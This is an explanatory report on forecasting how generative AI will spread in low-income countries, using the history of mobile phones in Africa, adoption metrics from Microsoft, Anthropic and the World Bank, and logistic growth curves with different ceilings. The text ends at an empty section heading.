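# Forecasting how AI will spread in low-income countries from the history of mobile phones

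## Choosing the comparison: what phones and AI share, and where they differ

Forecasters have little history of artificial intelligence (AI) to use in predicting how it will spread in low-income countries, the 25 countries in the World Bank's lowest income group in mid-2026. ChatGPT, the first chatbot with a mass audience, appeared only in November 2022. Forecasters therefore start from an older technology whose spread economists have measured, and correct for how AI differs from it. Mobile phones are the natural choice because they spread through poor countries within living memory and most people there will first use AI on a phone. The record of their spread is most detailed for sub-Saharan Africa, where most low-income countries are.

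### How phones spread in sub-Saharan Africa

Before mobile phones, most Africans had no telephone. Africa had about 8.2 million landlines in 1998, and telephone companies added only 2.4 million over the next ten years, according to *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (Aker and Mbiti, 2010). A landline needs wire run to every building that uses it, which is expensive where roads are poor and villages are far apart. Kenyan firms that wanted a landline waited 100 days on average, and most paid a bribe. The average bribe was $117, in a country where yearly income averaged $780 per person.

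A mobile network does without the wire. One base station serves everybody within five to ten kilometres, and operators could run it on a diesel generator where the grid was unreliable. In 1999 a signal reached 10% of Africans, mostly in North and South Africa. By 2008 it reached 60% of people south of the Sahara, some 477 million. Subscriptions on the continent rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008, growth of about 48% a year, even though the cheapest handset in Kenya cost half an average month's income. (Subscriptions are not people: some users held several SIM cards, and many shared one phone.)

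The industry did not foresee how quickly mobile phones would spread. In 1999 the Kenyan operator Safaricom projected that the whole Kenyan market would reach three million subscribers by 2020. By 2009 Safaricom alone had more than 14 million. One bad forecast is little evidence about forecasting in general, but this one came from a company with strong reasons to know its customers.

### Leapfrogging and general-purpose technology

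Skipping an older technology and going straight to a newer one is known to economists as leapfrogging, and Nigeria's adoption of mobile phones is a clear case. In 2000, its 122 million people had about 553,000 fixed lines. According to *Leapfrogging*, a study by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, Nigeria still has fewer than one fixed line per 100 people, compared with 91 mobile subscriptions per 100. *Leapfrogging* also explains why rich countries find such jumps harder. Once a country has paid for wires and exchanges, some people have an interest in keeping them and habits form around them, an inertia known as path dependency. Nigeria had almost no fixed-line network to protect.

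A landline does one job, and a mobile phone does the same job better, so a country loses little by skipping landlines. General-purpose technologies are different. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* defines them as technologies that affect the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions that build on them, and it counts AI among them, along with steam power, electricity and the internet. Their benefits come slowly because so much else has to change around them. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors did them much good, and firms with computers needed years to change how they worked. The things a technology needs to be useful, such as electricity, skills and local data, are called complements, and low-income countries lack these most.

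### Four candidates

The first step in forecasting is to choose a past technology to reason from. The plausible candidates for AI are mobile voice calls, mobile internet, computers and electricity, and they lead to very different predictions.

The best-known figures on speed come from World Bank staff, who put the delay between high-income countries' first use of a technology and its wide adoption in lower-income countries at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity, and 20 for computers and the internet. These are round numbers, and the two works cited for them measured something slightly different. *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (2020), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the same 80, 40 and 20 as the years from invention to widespread use, with no separate figure for poor countries. It also includes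 a guess of about 10 years for AI, which continues the halving. A forecasting rule based on that halving would rest on three data points.

The scholarly source is Comin and Mestieri (2017). *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. When they plotted the use of a technology over time, the curves for different countries had nearly the same shape. Late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. Lighter use shifts the curve down, and that gives the intensity of use, which they compare with the Western average after removing the effect of income. Their averages for the four candidates appear here with the World Bank's lags and some measures of present reach. The reach figures for electricity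 come from the Institute for Security Studies, and the rest come from *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone.

| Candidate | World Bank lag | Average years from invention to arrival | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) | Reach in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | not given | 14 | 48 | 92 phones per 100 people south of the Sahara |
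| Internet | 20 years | 6 | 47 | 37% of people south of the Sahara use it; 85% have a mobile signal for it |
| Computers | 20 years | 14 | 55 | 17% of adults own one, across 17 countries |
| Electricity | 40 years | 47 | 48 | 54% of people in the whole continent had it in 2019 |

The internet's lag is 20 years on one definition and 6 on another. The World Bank uses a third measure, the time between use reaching 3% of the population in high-income countries and reaching 3% in the rest of the world. That took six years for the internet and five months for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure counts devices or internet addresses, so one person can be counted twice, and 3% is a low threshold. Even so, a gap of months is much shorter than those recorded for earlier technologies, and a forecaster can safely assume that AI has already arrived nearly everywhere.

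Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries with shorter lags behind rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they were used grew. In non-Western countries, use relative to the West falls by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. Extending their fitted line to 2022 gives exp(−0.60 − 0.005 × 202), or about 0.20, so a typical non-Western country would settle at a fifth of Western use, before counting the further effect of being poorer. This is a long extrapolation from a line that accounts for only 11% of the variation. The same line would put internet use at about a quarter of the Western level, but Comin (2014), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, estimated about a third for the median non-Western country. Still, early figures for AI also show a large gap. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet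 users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones.

The right comparison depends on what is being forecast. Mobile internet is the better base for personal use of AI, because someone who asks a chatbot a question over WhatsApp must already be an internet user. The gap between 92 phones per 100 people and 37% of people online shows how far a forecast based on phones alone could overshoot. Mobile voice is the right comparison only for services that work by ordinary call or text message. Computers are a better fit for AI in offices, firms and ministries, where the delay comes from reorganising work. Electricity is the comparison to use for when AI might change a whole economy, which would come long after people start using it.

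### Likenesses and differences

Whichever base a forecast uses, it needs to adjust the phone record for how AI differs from phones. A difference can change when adoption starts to grow, how fast it grows, or its ceiling, the highest share of people AI can reach. Some differences help AI spread in one of these respects and hinder it in another.

| Feature | Mobile phones | AI chatbots | Change to a forecast based on phones |
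|---|---|---|---|
| New device | Users had to buy or share a handset | Run on phones people already own, though apps need a smartphone | Earlier start; ceiling closer to smartphone ownership than to phone ownership |
| Towers | Operators built them area by area | Use the networks already there | Faster start; no help to people outside coverage |
| Network effects | Strong: each subscriber gives the others one more person to call | Weak: the first user gets nearly the full value | Faster start, weaker growth later |
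| Price at launch | High | Free basic versions; users pay for data | Faster start |
| Literacy | Enough to dial a number | Reading and writing, often in a major language, unless the service handles speech | Lower ceiling |
| Speed of improvement | Gradual; a call stayed a call | New abilities within months | Higher, with a wider range of error |
| Ownership | Operators with masts and staff in the country | A few firms, mostly in the United States and China | Little change in speed; some risk of a sudden fall |
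| Content of its own | None; callers supply it | Produces its own answers, learned largely from foreign text | Higher where expertise is scarce, lower where answers fit badly |

Network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, slowed the spread of mobile phones at first and sped it up later. The first owner in a village had few people to call, but once half the village had phones, the other half were at a daily disadvantage without them. A chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on other users in this way, which helps to explain its quick start but also means that network effects won't speed up its spread later. People may learn about it from one another (40% of surveyed teachers in the Sierra Leone study had lent a colleague their phone to use the chatbot), but nobody is cut off from friends by not using it. A forecaster who copies the late, steep part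 of the phone curve will therefore probably guess too high.

Low literacy lowers the ceiling further. By the World Bank's figures, 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text as of 2024, and today's ten-year-olds will be the new adult users of the 2030s. Speech is the obvious remedy, but how much it raises the ceiling depends on how well models handle low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to train on.

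AI's rapid improvement makes past adoption curves less reliable for forecasting its spread. The price of processing a million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) with a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024, a roughly 280-fold drop. Handset prices also fell, but far more slowly. A forecast based on phones should therefore be higher, and its range should be wider because nobody can say which new abilities will matter to a farmer or a clerk.

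The ownership and content of AI models have no real counterpart in the history of mobile phones. A government can license the owner of a phone mast on its soil, but a foreign firm can withdraw a model or change its price from abroad. A model can also be wrong about local conditions in a way that a phone call cannot. One AI tool that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics did not match the conditions it was trained on. Such faults do not stop people from trying a tool, but they do stop some from coming back, so a forecast based on phones should adjust its estimate of lasting use more than its estimate of first use.

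### Two readings of the comparison

Optimists think AI may spread faster than phones did, because the network, the handsets and the habit of paying for airtime are already in place, and AI can use them at little extra cost. World Bank staff see promise in what they call "small AI", cheap tools that bring scarce expertise to people through voice calls and text messages on basic phones. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that AI may let people skip the web, as phones let them skip the landline. They gave 469 teachers in Sierra Leone a chatbot inside WhatsApp, which 91% of those surveyed already used daily. About half of the teachers used the chatbot at least monthly, while a quarter of those surveyed used web search for teaching that often. Loading an average web page took 3,107 times as much data as loading a chatbot answer. The share of trained teachers using the chatbot fell from 70% in the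 first month to roughly 25% by the seventeenth.

Skeptics think the phone is the wrong precedent because it was an exception. Comin calls the potential for leapfrogging "over-hyped". He argues that firms usually find a use for a new technology through familiarity with the one before it, and that skipping steps is too hard for most companies and people in most countries. The Brookings commentary argues that a country can skip landlines but can hardly skip general-purpose technologies, because computing requires electricity and each wave of technology taught firms business methods they needed for the next. On this view, phones spread so fast because they needed little of the electricity, connectivity and schooling that AI depends on and many low-income countries still lack. Skeptics see better guides to AI in computers and electricity, which also reached poor countries but were thinly used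 there for decades.

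## Deciding what to count: subscriptions, owners and users

After choosing a past technology to reason from, a forecaster has to decide what to count. Adoption is the share of a stated population that uses a technology in a stated period. Many published figures measure something similar but not identical, and the difference can be very large. In 2026, one widely quoted report put AI use in Kenya at 97.5% and another put it at 8.7%. Each figure follows from its report's method. The mobile phone industry had similar trouble with its figures in the 2000s.

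### Counting phones

Telephone companies count subscriptions because each active SIM card earns them money. This total can overstate the number of people using phones where one person keeps two SIM cards, perhaps because calls within a network are cheaper or because only one operator's signal reaches the family's village. In South Africa, subscriber totals were more than 20% too high. The total can also understate the number of users where people share phones. In Kenya in 2009, 47% owned a phone and 80% had access to one, so about two in five of those who could use a phone relied on somebody else's.

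Subscription counts can overstate the number of owners and understate the number of users in the same place. In a village of 100 adults, 30 might own a phone, ten of those owners might have a second SIM card, and another 40 people might borrow a phone. The village would then have 40 subscriptions, 30 owners and 70 users.

The gap between subscriptions and users also changes over time. Sharing is most common when handsets are new and expensive, while second SIM cards are most common when handsets are cheap and several operators compete. The number of subscriptions therefore tends to start below the number of users and end above it, so it grows faster. The 48% yearly growth in African subscriptions between 2000 and 2008 probably overstates how fast the number of users grew.

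The right count depended on its purpose. A company selling handsets in Kenya needed to know about the 47%. A clinic texting appointment reminders could plan on a figure nearer 80%, if it allowed for neighbours reading some messages first. The industry now also estimates the number of individual users. Kemp (2026), who compiles a long-running series of reports on internet use, cites an estimate of 5.83 billion in April 2026, or 70.4% of the world's population.

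Counts of AI users can contain both errors. Someone who uses ChatGPT on an office computer and Gemini on a phone may be counted twice. When several people use a chatbot on one phone, they may be counted as one user, as happened among the Sierra Leone teachers who lent colleagues their handsets.

### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft publishes the broadest set of national estimates, covering 147 economies. Its measure, the AI User Share, is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-step calculation, which is based on telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless their owners opt out.

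1. **Find the AI users among Windows users.** The researchers look for visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month, a threshold that covers everything the person does and not only AI, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) makes clear. Where unusually few owners share their records, they mix in the global average. A country whose opt-in rate is half the world's gets half its figure that way.
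2. **Correct for computer ownership.** They estimate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescale it so that the country with the fewest gets a multiplier of 0.1 and countries near the top get 1.
3. **Add phones.** They multiply by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in the country. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average.
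4. **Remove double counting.** They assume that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are independent, so the overlap is one share multiplied by the other.

Suppose that 3% of working-age people use AI on a computer and that phones carry three times as much web traffic as computers. The estimate for phones is then 9%, the overlap is 0.27%, and the total is 3 + 9 − 0.27 = 11.73%. These inputs are invented, but the total matches the figure Misra and colleagues published for Zambia, a southern African country with a yearly output of $1,331 per person. About three quarters of the total in this example comes from multiplying computer use by three to estimate phone use, which Microsoft did not observe directly.

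This matters most where people have phones but no computers. The journalist Aggrey Omboki cites figures from Kenya's Communications Authority showing that 97.6% of users rely on smartphones and only 5.1% on laptops. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) found in a telephone survey of seven African countries that 85% of those who go online do so mainly by mobile phone. In such places Microsoft infers everybody's behaviour from the few who own a Windows computer. Many of these owners are presumably office workers and students, who may well use AI more than other people do.

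Some of the corrections raise estimates and others lower them. The minimum multiplier of 0.1 raises estimates for the poorest countries, since the lowest-ranked country would receive it whether it had one computer for every 20 working-age people or one for every 200. Misra and colleagues added this minimum because their estimates for such countries would otherwise have looked unrealistically low, so it reflects their judgement of what is plausible as much as a measurement. The limit on the mobile ratio lowers estimates for countries that depend on phones much more than their neighbours do. The assumption of independence raises estimates slightly, because people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on another.

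The method misses some use. The Sierra Leone teachers who asked a chatbot questions inside WhatsApp did not visit any of the 19 services from a Windows computer, and neither does a farmer who gets advice by text message.

Where Microsoft has too little data for a country, it assigns the average for a group of neighbouring countries. In the table by Misra and colleagues, 17 of the 20 countries with output below $1,100 per person have a figure assigned this way. Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi, Ethiopia and four other countries all have 6.37%. Sierra Leone has the same 8.71% as Nigeria, Ghana and Mali.

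Dividing borrowed figures by internet use gives nonsensical results. By this calculation, 66% of Ugandans who are online use AI, more than the 61% in Singapore, the highest share among countries with their own data. The result for neighbouring Tanzania is 23%. The two differ only because an estimated 10% or so of people are online in Uganda, compared with about 28% in Tanzania.

Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for ChatGPT, and took strong search interest in countries such as Sri Lanka, Nepal and Pakistan as support for those results. Sri Lanka fits poorly, because its AI User Share is only 6.2%, less than half of India's 14.2%. Either searches are a poor guide to use, or many Sri Lankans use AI on phones in ways that don't show up in Windows records.

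### Conversations, web traffic and firms

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, measures use by conversations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations from August 2025. Their usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means as much use as its working-age population would predict. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India, for example, had 7.2% of the use and about 27% of the working-age people in the countries counted.

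The index measures use of one company's product, not the number of people who use it. A country with a few programmers who use Claude all day can score the same as one with many occasional users. Coding made up more than half of Indian use, against roughly a third worldwide, so heavy users may well account for much of India's score. Scores are also relative, so if every country doubled its use, every score would stay the same, and a country's score can fall while its use grows. The index is therefore useful for ranking countries at one date but unsuitable for fitting a growth curve.

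Appel and colleagues' national scores count only conversations on Claude's own site, because those were the only ones they could sort by country. The scores leave out traffic from companies that build Claude into their own services through a programming interface. If a health service in Lusaka used Claude to answer patients over WhatsApp, Zambia's score would not change.

From web traffic, World Bank staff estimate that 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries visited ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with nearly 25% in high-income countries. The estimate covers a single product, and its denominator leaves out everyone who is offline. Traffic can also mislead in small countries, where a few heavy users can skew the estimate. Misra and colleagues point out that an earlier World Bank ranking by this method put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top.

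The World Bank's traffic figure is very hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. About 27% of people in low-income countries are online, so 0.7% of internet users is about 0.2% of the population. Microsoft's figure for Uganda and its neighbours is more than thirty times as high. The World Bank's figure is too low as a measure of AI use in general, because it omits every other chatbot and probably much use through phone apps. Microsoft's is probably too high where computers are rare, because of the floor in its second step.

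Firm surveys can also give very high numbers. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function. A company of 10,000 people counts if one department uses AI, so the figure gives little idea of how many workers do. Surveys of workers produce lower figures. In one cited by Appel and colleagues, 40% of American employees reported using AI at work. In low-income countries, most people work on family farms or in small unregistered businesses, which firm surveys rarely reach. A firm survey there could measure AI use at banks and telephone operators well but give almost no information about its use in the country as a whole.

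### Why Kenya has four answers

Kenya is not a low-income country, but it best shows how the choice of method affects estimates of AI use, because researchers have measured use there in more ways than in any low-income country. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares that survey figure with Microsoft's 8.7%, and two other estimates fall in between.

| Who counts as a user | Out of whom | Period | Kenya |
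|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who used any AI tool in the past month | Online adults | Late 2025 | 97.5% |
| Anyone who used ChatGPT in the past month | Internet users aged 16 and over | Published July 2025 | 42.1% |
| Estimated users of generative AI, from Windows data | Internet users | Mid-2025 | 21.7% |
| Estimated users of generative AI, from Windows data | People aged 15 to 64 | Early 2026 | 8.7% |

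The 97.5% that Kemp reported comes from the research company GWI's survey of more than 240,000 people in 54 large economies. The survey counts features built into office and design software as AI. The 42.1%, from ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (2025), comes from a similar population but a much narrower question.

In mid-2025 Microsoft estimated that 7.8% of working-age Kenyans used AI, about a twelfth of the 97.5% survey figure. Part of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The two figures that Misra and colleagues give for Kenya imply that 36% of Kenyans were online, so counting only people online raises the estimate by a factor of 2.8. Asking about any AI tool instead of ChatGPT alone raises it by a further 2.3, though part of that may be growth between the two surveys. The remaining factor of about 1.9 may have two causes. People who answer online surveys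 are probably keener internet users than most, and Windows records are a poor guide to AI use in a country where people mostly go online by smartphone. Nobody has separated the two effects.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of countries. In GWI's survey, 71.5% of online adults in the United States had used AI in the past month, well below the share in Kenya. On Microsoft's measure, the United States was at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and Kenya at 8.7%. Kemp suggests that internet users in countries the survey did not cover may be more likely than average to use AI, since those in less developed economies were generally more likely to use it. That may be true of people already online, but it is not evidence that poorer countries as a whole are ahead.

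### Figures for 2026

Microsoft's series is the only one of these that covers whole working-age populations and comes out several times a year. The latest edition, published on 21 September 2026, covers the second quarter. Its main results appear in a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the earlier figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

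| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| South as a share of North | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% |

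The 16.2% figure is a poor guide to low-income countries. The world figure is consistent with the other two only if about four in five of the world's working-age people live in what Microsoft calls the Global South, so that group must include very populous countries such as India and China. By Microsoft's count, 66% of people in the Global South are online, compared with 27% in low-income countries.

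African figures are a better guide to low-income countries. Microsoft estimated that 23.1% of working-age people in South Africa used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site iAfrica. The figure was about 15% in Namibia and Botswana, 14.8% in Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, and below 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report* that adoption was probably still under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A fair current estimate for most low-income countries, using Microsoft's method, is therefore 5% to 10% of working-age people. The true share could be well below that where few people own computers.

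### Whether the gap is closing

Published figures support both the claim that poor countries are catching up and the claim that they are falling behind. The World Bank measured how much later poor countries reach a low threshold of use than rich ones, and that delay fell from six years for the internet to five months for ChatGPT. Microsoft measured how many people use AI at a given date, and found that the gap between the Global North and South has widened in every period since early 2025. Comin and Mestieri found the same combination of shorter delays and widening gaps in use in earlier technologies.

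Measuring the gap in points or as a ratio can also give different results. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the gap between North and South in Microsoft's data grew by almost three percentage points, yet the South's use stayed at 56 or 57% of the North's. When two groups grow at about the same proportional rate, the one that started higher gains more points. If the poorer group grows at a slightly faster rate, the gap can still widen in points while narrowing as a ratio. This happened between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the change was too small to draw conclusions from.

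Suppose, starting from the ChatGPT figures, that use doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% in low-income countries and rose from 25% to 30% in high-income countries. The ratio between them would fall from 36 to 21, but the gap would grow from 24.3 to 28.6 percentage points. A company looking for its fastest-growing market and a ministry worried about its citizens falling behind could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Giving both the ratio and the gap avoids this problem.

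One would also expect the gap in percentage points to widen early on even if poor countries later catch up completely. It grows while adoption in the leading countries is rising fast, and shrinks once they approach their ceiling. Eighteen months of data, with a world average below 20%, is too little to tell whether poor countries will catch up in AI use.

### People already online

AI use in poor countries looks much higher when measured as a share of internet users instead of all working-age people. Misra and colleagues estimated that 12% of working-age Zambians used AI in mid-2025, but 34% of Zambians with internet access did. They also compared the 15 countries with the lowest internet use, leaving out those with borrowed regional figures, with the rest. AI users made up 9% of working-age people in the 15 countries and 17% elsewhere, but among people online the 15 were ahead, at 23% against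 20%. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle in these countries is internet access, and that people who are online show no lack of demand.

There is something to this, but the 34% for Zambia needs three cautions.

About a third of Zambians are online, and in any country the first third online tends to be younger, richer and better educated than the rest. Misra and colleagues expect that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly. If everyone in Zambia came online and the newcomers used AI at half the present rate of 34%, national adoption would reach 23%. Applying the present rate to everyone would give a forecast about 50% higher.

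The division also mixes two populations, because the AI figure covers people aged 15 to 64 while the internet figure covers people of all ages. Zambia has many children, so the share of working-age people online is probably higher than 34%. If it were 45%, 26% of connected working-age people would be using AI.

Dividing a national estimate by the share of people online magnifies its errors when that share is small. If about a third of people are online, an error of two points in the national estimate becomes an error of about six points among people online.

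Microsoft's figures for larger groups weaken the claim that access is the main obstacle. In the first quarter of 2026, AI users equalled 31% of internet users in the Global North and 23% in the Global South. Measuring AI use among internet users instead of the whole population raises the South's rate from 56% of the North's to 77%, which closes about half the gap. The other half has to come from something else, such as cost, skills or how well chatbots handle local languages.

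### A rule for choosing

The safest approach is to write the forecast as a full sentence before looking for data, stating what share of which people will use what, through which channel and in which period. The forecaster then picks the measure that defines users and population the same way.

| What the forecaster wants to know | Measure to start from | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all working-age people using AI | Microsoft's AI User Share | Check that the country has its own estimate; if it has a regional average, widen the range |
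| Likely users of a WhatsApp service | Number of people who use WhatsApp, and records from a similar service | Records count accounts, and several people may share one phone |
| Likely users of a service by voice call or text | Number of people with access to a phone, including shared ones | Owners and subscriptions both give the wrong total |
| Demand among people already online | Survey of internet users, with a narrow question | Do not apply the result to people still offline |
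| Which countries use a product unusually heavily | Anthropic's index | No use for measuring growth |
| Use inside companies | Survey of workers, or of firms by size | Leaves out most workers in low-income countries |

For Zambia as a whole, that means starting from 11.7% of people aged 15 to 64 in mid-2025. Later points on the curve should come from the same series, because a switch of source can look like several years of growth. In Kenya, for example, a jump from 8.7% to 42.1% would come from a change in the question asked rather than growth. Where two measures match what is being forecast about equally well, the forecaster should run the forecast on both and make the range of error at least as wide as the gap between the results.

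## Fitting a growth curve and finding its ceiling

A forecaster who has the same measure at several dates can draw a curve through the points and extend it. Adoption usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as non-users run out. Economists most often describe this S shape with a logistic curve, which needs a speed, a midpoint and a ceiling. Once the forecaster assumes a ceiling, two dated figures are enough to work out the speed and the midpoint. Early figures are almost no help in choosing the ceiling, and that choice largely decides any ten-year forecast.

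### The logistic curve and two alternatives

In a logistic curve, adoption A at time t is

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the speed. The formula comes from an assumption about growth. In any short period adoption rises at the rate r × A × (1 − A/K), so the rise depends on how many people already use the technology and on what share of its potential users remain. Growth is slow when there are few users to copy, slow again when few people remain to copy them, and fastest halfway up.

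A rearranged version is easier to use:

ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − m)

The fraction is the number of people who use the technology divided by the number who could use it but do not yet. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by the same amount, r, every year, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. A forecaster can convert adoption figures from two years into log-odds and calculate the slope.

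Gompertz and Bass curves are the usual alternatives. A Gompertz curve, A = K × exp(−b × exp(−ct)), grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling instead of 50%, then slows more gradually. A Bass curve separates people who adopt on their own from people who copy others. Adoption rises at the rate (p + q × A/K) × (K − A), where p stands for independent adoption and q for imitation. If p is zero, this is the logistic curve, and if q is zero, the curve has no S shape and growth is fastest at the start. Since chatbots have weak network effects, a Bass curve for them should probably have a larger p and a smaller q than one for phones, but estimating the two separately takes more data than we yet have on AI adoption.

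### Kenyan phones and AI in the Global South

Aker and Mbiti found that 27% of Kenyans owned a handset in 2006 and 47% in 2009. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of ownership were 0.27/0.73, or 0.37, in 2006 and 0.47/0.53, or 0.89, in 2009. The logarithm of the odds rose from −0.99 to −0.12, a gain of 0.87 over three years, or 0.29 a year.

The same steps work for AI. Microsoft estimated that 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025 and 15.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The log-odds rose from −1.81 to −1.70 in the four and a half months between the midpoints of the two periods, or about 0.28 a year.

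Measured by log-odds, AI was therefore spreading through the Global South at about the speed of handsets through Kenya. Handset ownership rose by 6.7 percentage points a year and AI use by 3.5, but in proportional terms handsets grew about 20% a year and AI 27%. These more familiar measures conflict because handsets and AI started from different levels, which log-odds allow for.

At 0.28 a year, log-odds of −1.70 take about six years to reach zero, so half of working-age people would be using AI by the spring of 2032. With a ceiling of 40%, the same two figures give a higher speed of 0.37 a year. Adoption then passes 20% in 2027 but flattens out and never reaches half.

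### The calculation with newer figures

The newest figure for the Global South is 16.2%, for the second quarter of 2026. InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, also reported it in its summary of Microsoft's latest release. The table gives the speed between different pairs of figures and applies each speed to the newest figure, keeping the ceiling at 100%.

| Figures compared | Yearly gain in log-odds, dating each period at its midpoint | Year adoption reaches 50% | Yearly gain, dating each period at its end | Year adoption reaches 50% |
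|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second half of 2025 | 0.17 | 2036 | 0.17 | 2036 |
| Second half of 2025 and first quarter of 2026 | 0.28 | 2032 | 0.41 | 2030 |
| First and second quarter of 2026 | 0.24 | 2033 | 0.24 | 2033 |
| First half of 2025 and second quarter of 2026 | 0.22 | 2033 | 0.25 | 2033 |

Microsoft's documents leave it unclear whether each figure describes the whole period or only its last month. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) dates the second-half figure for the United Arab Emirates to "the end of 2025", and the map in the next edition is labelled March 2026. If the figures describe the last month of each period, the gap between them is three months instead of four and a half, and the speed for that pair is 50% higher.

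Rounding is another source of error. Microsoft publishes one decimal place, so the rise from 15.4% to 16.2% could be between 0.7 and 0.9 points. The speed could then be between 0.21 and 0.27, and the wait for 50% between six and eight years. Over the period from early 2025 to mid-2026, rounding changes the wait by only about half a year, because the same error is small relative to the larger rise.

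Seasons may explain part of the jump in early 2026. Misra and colleagues pooled months going back to late 2024, partly to even out seasonal effects, but a single quarter's figure still includes them. For example, if students use chatbots less in the long school holidays, growth will seem to speed up in the first quarter after a half-year that included one. Comparing the same months of different years avoids this problem. The first two quarters of 2026 average 15.8%, against 13.1% in the first half of 2025, a gain of 0.22 in one year, which puts the halfway date in late 2033. (If the 2025 figure includes some months of 2024, the true gap is longer and the speed slightly lower.) The estimate of six years, which rested on one quarter's growth, was about a year and a half too short.

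The choice of curve affects the forecast about as much as the choice of dates. A Gompertz curve through the first and last figures, also with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in 2036.

### Why early figures fit almost any ceiling

At the start of a logistic curve, A is small next to K, so the term (1 − A/K) is close to 1 and the ceiling has little effect on growth. A low ceiling with a high speed then produces almost the same path as a high ceiling with a low speed. To illustrate, we can fit three curves, each with a different ceiling for the Global South, through the figures for the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

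| Ceiling | Speed | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | 14.5% | 15.5% | 23% | 25% |
| 40% | 0.30 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 28% | 36% |
| 100% | 0.22 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 32% | 59% |
| Microsoft's estimate | | 14.1% | 15.4% | | |

The three curves differ by no more than about a tenth of a point on the dates in between, and all of them miss the figure for the second half of 2025 by more than that, so nobody could choose among them from these data. By 2035, however, they are 34 points apart. Even the 25% curve has already passed its midpoint, but its slowdown over a year is too small to distinguish from rounding. By mid-2027 it will be a full point below the 100% curve (18.9% against 19.9%), and a forecaster could begin to rule one of them out.

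Looking at countries that are further ahead is a natural way round the problem, but it can mislead. Misra and colleagues plotted AI use against income per person and saw it level off at 25% to 40% among richer countries. They called this a "potential ceiling", given current conditions. It was a snapshot of countries whose use was still rising. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of countries above 40% went from five to ten. By the second quarter the United Arab Emirates had reached 73.3%, according to InfoQuest. (IT之家 gives 70.1% for that quarter, which is the figure Microsoft published for the quarter before.)

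A more defensible ceiling is the share of people who have what they need to use AI. Microsoft puts electricity access in the Global South at 88.9%, internet access at 65.7% and basic digital skills at 48.2%. With internet access as the ceiling, the Global South reaches 50% adoption in 2035 instead of 2033, and with digital skills as the ceiling it never reaches 50%. About 27% of people in low-income countries are online, so that is today's ceiling there for chatbots that need the internet. These shares cover people of all ages, so they are probably a little too low as ceilings for working-age people.

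Ceilings also change over time. One based on internet access rises each time an operator connects another district, so it needs its own forecast.

The choice of ceiling matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in Zambia rose from 11.7% in the first half of 2025 to 13.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Projecting that growth to mid-2030 gives 22% with a ceiling of 100%, and 21% with a ceiling of 34%, which is roughly the share of Zambians now online. Five years later, the two forecasts are 38% and 27%. A ministry would therefore need to settle on a ceiling before planning for 2035, but could plan for 2030 without one.

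### Forecasts that failed

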